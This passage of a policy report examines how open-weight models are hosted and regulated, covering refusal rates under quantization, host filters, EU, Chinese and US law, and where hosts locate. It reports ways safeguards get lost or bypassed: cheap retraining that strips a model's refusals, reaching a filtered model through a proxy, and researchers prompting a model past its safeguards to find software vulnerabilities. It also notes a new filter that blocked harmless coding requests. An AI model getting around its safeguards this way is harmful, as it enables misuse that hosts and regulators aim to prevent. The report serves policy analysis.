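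The effect of 4-bit rounding on refusals depends on the model. According to *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026), one small Llama model became less willing to comply with harmful requests, while two small Qwen models became slightly more willing. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on harmful medical requests fell from 37% to 31%, while its accuracy on medical exam questions hardly changed. An audit that checks only whether a host's copy answers correctly could therefore miss a drop in refusals.

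Hosts can also compress the KV cache, the running memory a model keeps of a conversation while it answers. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports refusal rates on 320 harmful prompts. Llama 3.1 8B refused 65% at 16, 8 and 4 bits but only 35% at 2 bits. An older 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model refused 52% at full precision and 50% at 4 bits, but at 4 bits it answered 13% of the prompts it had refused at full precision and refused some others it had answered.

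Two hosts with identical weights but different default settings could differ in safety more than an ordinary 8-bit copy differs from its original. Qwen3 models, for example, have a switch that makes them reason at length before answering. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) turned it on without changing the weights, and the share of unsafe answers rose at all four model sizes they tested. The increase ranged from 1.7 percentage points for the largest model to 9.1 for the second smallest, and was statistically significant for all but the largest.

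All these experiments used models far smaller than Kimi K3 or GLM 5.3, and none ran on a commercial host. They suggest that moderate quantization poses little threat to refusals, especially since AISI's testers found few refusals in recent open models to begin with. They don't show what happens when a host compresses a model much further than it admits.

### Refusals at different hosts

No published study appears to have sent the same harmful requests to several ordinary hosts of an open model and compared their refusal rates. The fidelity audits can't substitute for such a study. A host that closely matches the original probably keeps the model's trained refusals, at least on prompts like those in the test. But a request to pick a digit doesn't trigger a misuse filter, so a host with a thorough filter would get the same score as a host with none. The audits also don't cover identity checks,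 logging or account bans, which can't be seen in the text of an answer.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models through OpenRouter. Filters outside the model blocked about 2% of all requests, but none of those sent to the open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. This is consistent with hosts of open models rarely running filters that block requests outright. However, the study doesn't identify the hosts, and if a filter had replaced an answer with a polite refusal, it would have looked like a refusal by the model itself.

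A second study, *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), directly compared harmful output at "shadow APIs", an unusual kind of reseller that offers access to well-known models without disclosing where it gets that access. The study found researchers using 17 of them. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and the services often lacked legal documents such as terms of service, so a buyer may have no published rules to compare.

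Zhang and colleagues tested three resellers with prompts meant to get past refusals and had another model rate the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1. The resellers' answers were rated sometimes more harmful than those from the official services and sometimes less. On one set of prompts, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 through the official service and 0.04 through one reseller, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through the official service and about 0.67 through all three resellers. DeepSeek's chat model, the only one of the three models with open weights, showed smaller differences, also in both directions.

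A lower score did not necessarily mean better safeguards. Gemini's accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 84% to about 37% at the same resellers, so its harmful answers may just have been worse answers. Eleven of the 24 endpoints also failed a check of the model's identity, and a model that one reseller sold as DeepSeek most resembled a small Google model. These results show how unreliable undisclosed resellers are, but they are weak evidence about companies that openly host open models.

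The third study, *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), tested how well models read company reports. A filter on Moonshot's own API refused 20 questions to Kimi K2.6 as "high risk". The same questions all received answers through NanoGPT, a third-party proxy that passes requests to the same Moonshot system. The table shows how many finance questions each service blocked.

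| Service | Model | Questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own API | Kimi K2.6 | 20 |
| NanoGPT | Kimi K2.6 | 0 of the same 20 |
| DeepSeek's own API | R1, V3.1 and V3.2 | 5 for each model |
| Z.ai's own API | GLM 5 | 3 |
| OpenRouter | GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-Max | 0 |
| NanoGPT | ERNIE 5.1 | 0 |

These filters target political content rather than requests for help with crime. All three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor company Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes Xi Jinping. Two of Moonshot's refusals concerned the clothing company Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions protests in Hong Kong, and six concerned Nintendo for no apparent reason. Still, the comparison shows how any host-level safeguard can disappear when customers reach a model by another route.

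Moving to another host does not remove restrictions in the weights. DeepSeek's official app adds filters on top of what the model itself has learned to avoid (*Six misconceptions about large language models*, 2026). *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compared ten models from the United States, China and elsewhere. The Chinese models, even the open-weight ones, were more likely to refuse a request about China than an identical request about a foreign or fictional country. So a customer who leaves the developer's service avoids its filters but still gets some of the political refusals, unless someone retrains the model.

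### Cost-cutting and customer demand

Hosts may leave out a safeguard because it costs too much or because customers don't want it. Only the first reason fits a race to the bottom, in which hosts lower their standards to match cheaper rivals.

So far, the measurements support the first explanation for compute but not for safeguards. Some hosts run cheaper versions of a model, which is tempting because customers can't easily see the difference in quality. None of these studies shows a host dropping a misuse filter to cut its price, and the earlier calculation suggests that most hosts would keep the saving instead of lowering their prices.

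Evidence for the second explanation is more direct, though it comes from cases rather than market data. An analyst whose question about Nintendo triggers a political filter has good reason to use another route. Hugging Face's responders had a similar reason to leave the commercial services. Such customers would avoid a filter even if it cost them nothing.

Prices and advertising could help show whether a host dropped its filters to save money or to attract customers who dislike them. A host saving money has no reason to mention the missing filters, since the customers it wants are looking at the price. A host serving people who dislike filters would advertise their absence and could charge as much as its filtered competitors, or more. If cost is the main cause, a cheap filter shared by many hosts would bring some safeguards back, but it would not affect customers who choose a host because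 it has no filter.

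## Which country's law reaches a host

Several governments can claim authority over the same host at once, although the fourth step of the claim is that a host answers to the law of the country it operates from. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main grounds for such authority in international law. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct that takes place inside its borders or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act.

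A government can pass a law that covers foreign companies far more easily than it can enforce it. Its police and courts have power only within its own territory, so a foreign host has reason to obey mainly if it has something there to lose, such as machines, money, staff or paying customers.

### One host and five governments

Suppose a company registered in Singapore rents machines in Malaysia, uses them to run Kimi K3, a model Moonshot developed in China, and sells the inference to software companies in France. The machines use Nvidia chips, so the United States also has an interest.

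| Ground for jurisdiction | Government in this example | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Machines on its territory | Malaysia | Inspect the data center, seize machines, cut the power |
| Place of incorporation | Singapore | Fine the company, ban its directors, dissolve it |
| Nationality of the parent company | None, unless a foreign firm buys the host | Order the parent to change how the host operates |
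| Customers in its market | France, applying French and EU law | Fine the host, forbid French firms to buy from it, block its website |
| Goods or software under export rules | United States, through the chips | Refuse licenses for more chips, punish whoever supplies them |

Malaysia has the most direct power over the host because it can physically shut down the service. But the host only rents its machines, so it could move to a data center in another country if it found enough free chips there. Copying Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes would take about 20 minutes on a 10-gigabit connection. Singapore can close the company, but the founders could then register a new one elsewhere, though this would take time and might lose them a few contracts.

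If an American firm bought the host, the United States could give orders to the buyer, which would control the host. The location of the machines may then matter little. Microsoft once refused to hand over a customer's emails because they were on a server in Dublin. Congress responded in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which obliges American cloud companies to produce data they control wherever they store it. Richardson and colleagues note that China also compels its companies to hand over data held abroad.

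France's ability to enforce its law against a host depends on what the host has to lose there. A host with a Paris office has to take a French fine seriously, while one with no presence in the country could ignore it until France blocked its website or stopped its customers from buying. DeepSeek took a similar position in January 2025, when it told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores at about the same time. Italians could still use DeepSeek's models through other hosts.

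China, where the model comes from, has almost no power over the host. It can punish Moonshot or forbid the company to publish its next model. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), officials discussed export limits in July 2026 with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Such limits would block overseas access to new models, but hosts would keep the copies they already have.

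Moonshot has a claim on the host through its license. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) reported that newer Chinese licenses require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer could in principle use such terms to demand safeguards, but it would have to sue to enforce them, and courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights.

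### What the EU AI Act requires of a host

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, covers any company that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It also covers companies outside the EU that develop or use an AI system whose output is used in the EU. For example, if a French employer pays a firm in Singapore to rank job applicants with AI, the firm falls under the Act even if its software never enters the EU.

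The Act's reach is wide, but its duties depend on a company's role. Most fall on the "provider", a company that develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Some fall on the "deployer", which uses a system in its work. The Act also distinguishes a model, such as Kimi K3, from a system, which adds components such as a user interface.

The French software company in the example is the developer of a system, its writing assistant. It must make sure users know they are dealing with AI and that generated text carries a machine-readable mark. Moonshot is the developer of the model. The host in Singapore, which sells raw access to Moonshot's model, seems to be neither a developer nor a deployer. The Act also covers importers and distributors, but defines them in terms of systems, not models. On the most natural reading, a company that only hosts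 someone else's model has almost no duties under the Act. If the host opened its own chat site for French users, it would become the developer of a system and have the same transparency duties as the French company.

Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

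Open-source developers are exempt from the first two of those duties, and from appointing a representative in the EU, if they publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use under a free license. They lose the exemption if the model poses systemic risk. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also deny it to models whose license restricts commercial users above a certain size, which could rule out models released under the newer Chinese licenses.

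Removing the exemption adds duties for Moonshot but none for the host. Moonshot might have to assess how criminals could misuse Kimi K3, and it could train the model to refuse more requests, but Moonshot still could not install a filter on the machines in Malaysia.

#### When a host becomes a developer

Under the Commission's guidelines, a host that retrains a model can count as its developer if the retraining uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the host cannot find out how much compute the original took, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations. A host above the threshold has a developer's duties for the part it changed.

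Removing a model's refusals takes far less compute than the Commission's threshold. According to the House committees' report, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), modification cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest open model from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400. At $2 an hour for a high-end chip, that sum buys 2,200 hours and at most about 8 × 10^21 operations, and the threshold is some 400 times higher.

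A host could therefore remove a model's refusals and sell the result in France without becoming its developer under the guidelines. Compressing the model wouldn't make the host its developer either, since rounding the weights involves little or no training. The guidelines do not bind the courts, which could decide that removing safeguards matters more than the compute it takes.

Heavier retraining can make a company the developer of the new version under the Act. Anysphere built Composer 2, a model in its Cursor coding tool, on a base model from Moonshot. It would be the developer of Composer 2 if it used more than a third as much compute as Moonshot had.

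#### Dates and the ban on sexual deepfakes

The EU AI Act applies in stages. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules on high-risk uses, which had been due to take effect in August 2026, but left the duties on general-purpose models in place.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
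| August 2, 2025 | Duties on developers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those developers; transparency duties for AI systems |
| December 2, 2026 | Ban on systems that make sexual images of people without their consent |
| August 2, 2027 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring |
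| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The negotiators added the ban on sexual deepfakes in the same agreement. It also covers child sexual abuse material, and it applies both to systems built to produce such content and to systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent it. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a misuse filter. But this ban too concerns systems, so it would cover an image-generation website more clearly than a host that sells access to a bare model.

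EU data protection law also reaches the host through the companies that send it personal data. A French company that sends its customers' data to a host in Singapore needs a contract that limits what the host may do with it, and must make sure the data stays protected abroad. These rules give the host another reason to keep few logs.

The Act thus gives a host little reason to leave Europe. A host in Paris that sells only model access has no more duty under the Act to filter prompts than one in Singapore.

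### China's rules for public AI services

Chinese law applies to hosts much more directly because it puts duties on whoever runs a service. The Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China, including through an API. The company is responsible for what its service generates and must act against users who use it to break the law. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

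These duties probably explain much of the political filtering on Moonshot's and DeepSeek's own APIs. They do not apply to services that the public in mainland China cannot use, so the Singapore host can run the same weights without those filters. If the host offered an unapproved service to the Chinese public, China's internet regulator could tell network operators to block it.

A host that wants Chinese customers can't escape China's rules by moving its machines. Like the EU, China binds foreign hosts through access to its market, but it also requires specific safeguards and controls the network well enough to enforce them.

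### American law and the June 2026 directive

No general federal law requires an American host to filter requests, check customers' identities or keep logs for abuse monitoring. Federal law does require online services to report child sexual abuse material they discover, but not to search for it. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, so it does not cover an ordinary host.

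In June 2026 the U.S. government tried to use export law to control access to hosted models. On June 9, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while a few partners used Mythos 5 for cyber defense. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to either one, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

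The license requirement applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide within a day.

#### Whether access to a model is an export

The Commerce Department based the letter on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. It had often sent companies similar letters about selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

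The order treated answering a foreigner's prompt as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had advised companies that using cloud software remotely was not an export if the customer received no underlying technology or source code. Fable 5 users received only the model's answers, not its weights. Commerce could reply that access still gives away part of the technology, because a competitor can train its own model on the answers (a technique called distillation).

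Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that argument weak. Engineers can also reconstruct a finished program's source code, yet export rules do not treat giving the program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The essay concluded that the order's legal basis was novel and uncertain. On June 23, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

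Even if the theory were sound, it would fit open-weight models poorly. Export rules exempt widely disseminated software, and according to the essay, Anthropic had a plausible claim to that exemption. The claim would be much stronger for weights that anyone can download. Kimi K3 is also a Chinese product, so an American export rule does not obviously apply to the model, wherever a host runs it.

#### How the controls ended

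Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards.

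The United States thus got one host to strengthen a safeguard for customers worldwide in under three weeks, though no law required it. Officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

This worked because each company controlled every copy of its model offered to the public. An order to American hosts of Kimi K3 would leave hosts in other countries free to continue. Anthropic also found that an earlier Kimi model, K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable 5 finding, and write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the order was unnecessary, and the comparison covers only what Amazon reported. Still, a user who lost access to Fable 5 could have done that task with K2.7, which American export controls did not cover.

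### American control through chips

The United States has more legal control over chips, because its export rules still apply when American technology moves from one country to another. Since November 19, 2026, Commerce has required a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered or have an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now need a license too, except for certain buyers headquartered in the United States.

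The rule responds to jurisdictional arbitrage. Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips could rent them in third countries. The Commerce Department's export-control bureau said it designed the rule to stop these rentals from getting around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

The example host could keep serving its French customers on the chips it already rents, but its data center would need a license for additional Nvidia chips. The data center might also need one if Moonshot itself rented the machines to sell Kimi K3. Commerce could in principle make safeguards a condition of such licenses. So far, its stated concern has been who gets the computing power, not how users might misuse the model.

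Even so, the rule pushes data centers toward one host-level safeguard, because they must find out who their large customers are, and who owns those customers, to know whether they need a license. This is much less than checking everyone who buys tokens through a router.

In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate remote access to export-controlled goods. The bill's effect on inference would depend on whether selling a model's answers counts as remote access to the chips that produce them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

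The Cloud Security Act, a June 2026 bill, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). The bill could cover companies that rent out machines for inference, but the reports would probably come from companies that already look for misuse. Neither bill centers on filters or account bans.

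### Proposals against Chinese models

American companies can already run Chinese open-weight models without dealing with a Chinese company. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on machines in the United States, and its assistant handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Bot Mutiny reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. American law applies to such a service but doesn't prohibit it.

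Z.ai is on the U.S. Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what companies may send to it. The listing doesn't stop an American host from downloading a Z.ai model and selling access to it.

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into these models. They compared the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which spread through American telephone networks because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace that equipment. The chairmen warned that models are harder to trace, because anyone can download, adapt and rename them.

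*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarizes the chairmen's 12 recommendations. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and to create a standard for recording a model's origin. They also propose an "AI bill of materials" listing an AI product's components. A host would have to separate Chinese models from any service it sold to federal contractors, but could keep selling them to everyone else.

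A ban on buying Chinese models for such work would be easier to enforce than a ban on hosting them. The government can cancel a contract wherever the contractor's host is, but it would have trouble punishing a host in Singapore that never dealt with it. The ban would burden buyers. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take up to six months, though it could switch most other uses almost immediately.

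Lawmakers had already proposed a narrower version in June 2025, a bill to keep federal agencies from using AI from foreign adversaries (Baksh and Friedman, 2025, *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech*). Like the chairmen's proposal, it targets certain buyers.

Other proposals would reach hosts or distributors directly. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would ban imports of AI technology developed in China, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Read broadly, it could make downloading a Chinese model's weights a crime. Congress has not passed it. An essay in War on the Rocks urges Congress to extend software liability to the distribution of AI models but does not settle how much responsibility a platform such as Hugging Face should bear.

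These proposals mostly concern where a model comes from. An American host could satisfy a ban on Chinese models by switching to Amazon's Ergo and still run no misuse filter. A foreign host could keep serving Kimi K3 to Americans unless the law also covered its customers, its payments or the router that sends it their requests.

### How much computing power American companies run abroad

The U.S. government might reach foreign hosts through the companies that run their data centers. Richardson and colleagues tried to measure the extent of that reach. They searched for data center projects in 193 countries with the AI search tool Perplexity, then with Google and industry databases where needed. They recorded each project's size, purpose and owners and reviewed the entries by hand. By the third quarter of 2024 they had identified 775 existing and planned projects outside the United States, in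 123 countries and worth $360 billion.

For each project, they looked for the operator, the company that runs the data center or provides its cloud services. They then weighted projects by investment, as a rough substitute for computing power, because few owners disclose how many chips they have.

| Nationality of operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
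|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Other countries, or not identified | 74% | 47% | 44% |

American companies therefore ran fewer than a fifth of the projects but about half of the investment. Richardson and colleagues combined this with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is inside the United States. American companies run 48% of the remaining 46%, so US authority could extend to

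0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76,

or about 76% of global capacity. The same calculation for AI data centers gives 80%.

These figures are uncertain in both directions. The researchers could not identify the operator for 36% of the investment. Among projects with a known operator, American companies accounted for about 75% of investment, and applying that share to all foreign projects would raise the total to about 89%. But little information about Chinese data centers is public, so the sample probably overstates the American share outside the United States. The 54% figure comes from a count of the very large data centers that the biggest cloud companies run, most of which are American. The survey ended before the construction boom of 2025 and 2026.

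In the example, the Malaysian data center might belong to Microsoft. The United States could then order Microsoft to identify the host, keep records on it or stop renting to it, even though the host and its customers are foreign. Malaysia and Singapore might object, and Richardson and colleagues expect the United States would have to negotiate such claims of jurisdiction with the countries where the data centers are.

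Even if the United States had authority over 76% of capacity, it would not control 76% of inference. Congress has not required cloud companies to police how their customers run models, so the United States would need a new rule before it could use most of that authority against hosts that run models without safeguards. If it adopted one, a host could look for a data center outside American control. Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion in projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa.

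The remaining 24% of global capacity could hold a great many permissive hosts, since 16 high-end chips can be enough to run a model like Kimi K2. American chip rules would still cover many of these hosts, because every AI project in the sample that disclosed its processors used American designs.

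## Where hosts locate and whether regulation moves them

If light rules attracted hosts and helped them undercut their rivals, the cheapest copies of a popular model would come from lightly regulated countries. A rough check is possible with DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 and Kimi K3, two open-weight models that many companies host. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, calculates each host's average charge for completing one task from the company's test set. This figure is more informative than a list price because it includes the discounts hosts give on text they have already processed.

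| Model | Host | Headquarters | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | DeepSeek | China | $1.77 |
| | Nebius | Netherlands | $1.85 |
| | Novita | United States | $1.86 |
| | DigitalOcean | United States | $2.20 |
| | SiliconFlow | Singapore | $2.52 |
| | GMI | United States | $2.66 |
| | DeepInfra | United States | $2.98 |
| | Baseten | United States | $4.95 |
| Kimi K3 | Nebius | Netherlands | $1.81 |
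| | Databricks | United States | $1.86 |
| | DigitalOcean | United States | $1.93 |
| | Fireworks | United States | $1.94 |
| | Moonshot | Singapore | $2.37 |

The DeepSeek prices come from Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* in early December 2026, and the Kimi prices come from a similar Artificial Analysis comparison in the second half of the year. The two models ran at different reasoning settings, so prices are comparable only within the same model. Most of the countries come from OpenRouter's *Providers* as of May 2026. The countries are where the companies have their headquarters, which may be far from their machines. OpenRouter's *List all providers* has separate fields for headquarters and data centers, and its sample entry lists OpenAI's headquarters in the United States and its data centers in the United States and Ireland.

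The cheapest hosts are not in the least-regulated countries. DeepSeek operates from China, which has the strictest rules for public AI services, although those rules don't cover customers abroad. Nebius is Dutch and subject to EU law. American hosts of the DeepSeek model charge from $1.86 to $4.95, a larger difference than that between any two countries' cheapest hosts. Nebius's low price for Kimi K3 doesn't seem to come from a degraded copy, since its version scored 100% of what Moonshot's own service scored on three capability tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*.

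The pattern is similar in OpenRouter's wider list, which gave a country for 52 of its 67 hosts in May 2026: 37 in the United States, six in Singapore, three in China, three in the EU, two in Israel and one in Indonesia. The American hosts processed about 57% of the month's tokens, including those for closed models, the Singaporean hosts 24%, the Chinese hosts 13% and the European hosts 1%. No host listed its headquarters in Bermuda, Guernsey or any other offshore center in Nussbaum's imagined example.

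Arbitrage can't explain much of the gap between the United States' large share of model hosting and Europe's. The United States regulates hosting lightly, but the EU AI Act also puts almost no duties on a host that sells only model access.

### What decides where the machines go

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, models the value of an identical 100-megawatt AI data center in each of ten countries. It counts construction, chips, electricity, staff, taxes and revenue over 12 years, plus the value of the site afterward. The total for the United States is roughly $10 billion. The table shows how much various changes would reduce that value.

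| Change to an American data center | Value lost |
|---|---|
| One-year delay in opening | $543 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| Loss of state tax incentives | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

Delay is costly because a data center of this size can earn nearly $200 million a month. Chips and other computing equipment make up most of the construction budget and cost about the same everywhere, so cheap land or labor helps little. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. In their model, the Emirates ranked first, 3.5% ahead of the United States, and Germany ranked last. The model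 relies on public data and many debatable assumptions, so the order of the countries is more reliable than the exact gaps.

The model does not include rules on how people may use AI, but these could matter a great deal if a country imposed them on data centers. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that 5% more revenue would raise a data center's value by about 8.5%. By the same ratio, a filter that cost 2.5% of revenue, as it might for a model priced at $2 per million tokens, would reduce the value by about $425 million if the data center bore the whole cost. Doubling the price of electricity would reduce it only slightly more. AI rules have probably failed to move data centers because no government has yet imposed expensive ones on them, rather than because owners would ignore the expense.

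There is good evidence, however, of arbitrage over permits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute America's speed in building to developers who choose friendly states, often far from big cities, to avoid political and bureaucratic obstacles. Some developers have reportedly turned from Germany to Belgium because Germany's grid is congested.

Security can matter more than fast permits in where hosts locate. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' scenario of a prolonged war, the Emirates fall from first place to sixth.

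A small host rents chips that someone else has installed, which limits its choice of countries. A 2024 count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), found that cloud companies offered AI chips in only 30 countries. A country without these chips can't attract inference even if it has no AI rules, and new American licensing requirements make the chips harder for some countries to obtain.

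The customer's location matters less for now. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that the time a request takes to reach a distant data center is insignificant in most uses of AI, though it could become important for robots, self-driving cars and live translation. Privacy and data-sovereignty laws have a stronger effect because they require some work to stay in the customer's country. They lead hosts to put machines in strict markets, the opposite of what the arbitrage claim predicts.

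### Moving machines, moving the company and leaving a market

Writers on regulatory arbitrage often treat three kinds of move as one.

A host can move its computing to another country by renting chips there. This changes which government can cut the power or seize the hardware, but the host's customers stay where they were, and the same law still protects them.

A host can also move its legal entity, the company that signs contracts and takes payments. Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) calls Moonshot a "Beijing-based startup", while OpenRouter lists it under Singapore, as did Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) in October. OpenRouter also lists Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba's international cloud under Singapore. A Singapore address makes it easier to sell abroad and may reassure customers who worry about Chinese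 law. Avoiding China's content rules is a less likely motive, since they don't cover sales abroad. The address also doesn't free the business from the Chinese government's authority if the parent company is still Chinese.

American companies also move between states. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* notes that Tesla and SpaceX moved their legal homes from Delaware to Texas, and that Delaware gets about a third of its revenue from business franchise taxes. A government that depends on registrations like this has a clear motive to please the companies that register.

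Finally, a host can stop serving a strict market. Google and Meta left China rather than accept its censorship laws, and Meta and Apple have delayed AI products in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. When the developer of a closed model withdraws, local customers lose the product. Withdrawal has much less effect on customers of an open-weight model, because other hosts can serve it. If Nebius stopped selling Kimi K3 to French companies, they could buy it from Fireworks the same day. They would then be using an American host instead of one with a Dutch headquarters, which EU authorities can easily reach.

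### The shortage of European hosts in mid-2026

In mid-2026, the Italian website AI-Radar reported that 16 companies offered Z.ai's GLM 5.2 on OpenRouter and that none was European. This seemed to show European hosts abandoning Chinese models. AI-Radar called it a "disappearance" and warned that companies with sensitive data would have to send it abroad or run the model themselves.

The article relied on a Reddit user's observation about one router and gave no earlier count, so it can't show that European hosts left. Other models had European hosts at about the same time. TokenMonopoly's *Best value Kimi K2.6 API providers*, a price comparison from around June, listed 22 hosts, including Nebius and the Swedish company Inceptron, which was the third cheapest. TokenMonopoly's *Best value DeepSeek V4 Pro API providers* listed 15 hosts, none of them European, but Artificial Analysis listed Nebius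 as a host of the same model. By the end of the year, Nebius was the cheapest host of Kimi K3 in the table above.

A narrower version of the complaint is accurate. In late November 2026, 17 hosts offered DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 on OpenRouter, but customers could not get it through the router's option to keep processing inside the EU, according to OpenRouter's *DeepSeek*.

Europe's shortage of computing power is a more plausible explanation than the law for why European companies sold Kimi K2.6 but not GLM 5.2. The EU has less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI computing, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and only three of the hosts on OpenRouter's May list were in the EU. AI-Radar didn't blame any law, and the EU AI Act treats companies hosting either model much the same.

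### A game between governments and firms

In *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game in which governments and companies take turns. The government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, each company decides whether to comply or evade. The government then either tolerates the evasion or steps up enforcement, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad. A company that faces tougher enforcement can still leave the market.

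In Lancieri and colleagues' game-theoretic model, the outcome within a country can be no regulation, compliance, partial evasion or withdrawal. They expect compliance when evading costs more than complying, or when companies fear that the government will get tougher later.

They give no numbers, but the costs in the earlier example of a host charging 40 cents per million tokens show how the choice might work. Suppose France required every host with French customers to run a filter, check identities and review flagged accounts, and that French customers made up a tenth of the host's sales. The host makes 12 cents of profit per million tokens with the filter and 17 cents without it, and the identity checks and reviewers cost $500,000 a year.

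| Host's choice | Yearly profit from France at 1 trillion tokens a month | Yearly profit from France at 10 trillion tokens a month |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Loss of $356,000 | $940,000 |
| Evade | $204,000 minus expected penalty | $2.04 million minus expected penalty |
| Withdraw | 0 | 0 |

The smaller host never complies. It evades if the expected penalty is below $204,000 a year and withdraws if it is higher. The larger host evades until the expected penalty passes $1.1 million, and then complies. Tougher enforcement would therefore leave France with fewer but better-protected hosts, unless customers of the departed hosts moved to others that France couldn't punish. No host in this example has to move its machines or its headquarters. A host that already ran the same safeguards for other customers would pay much less to comply.

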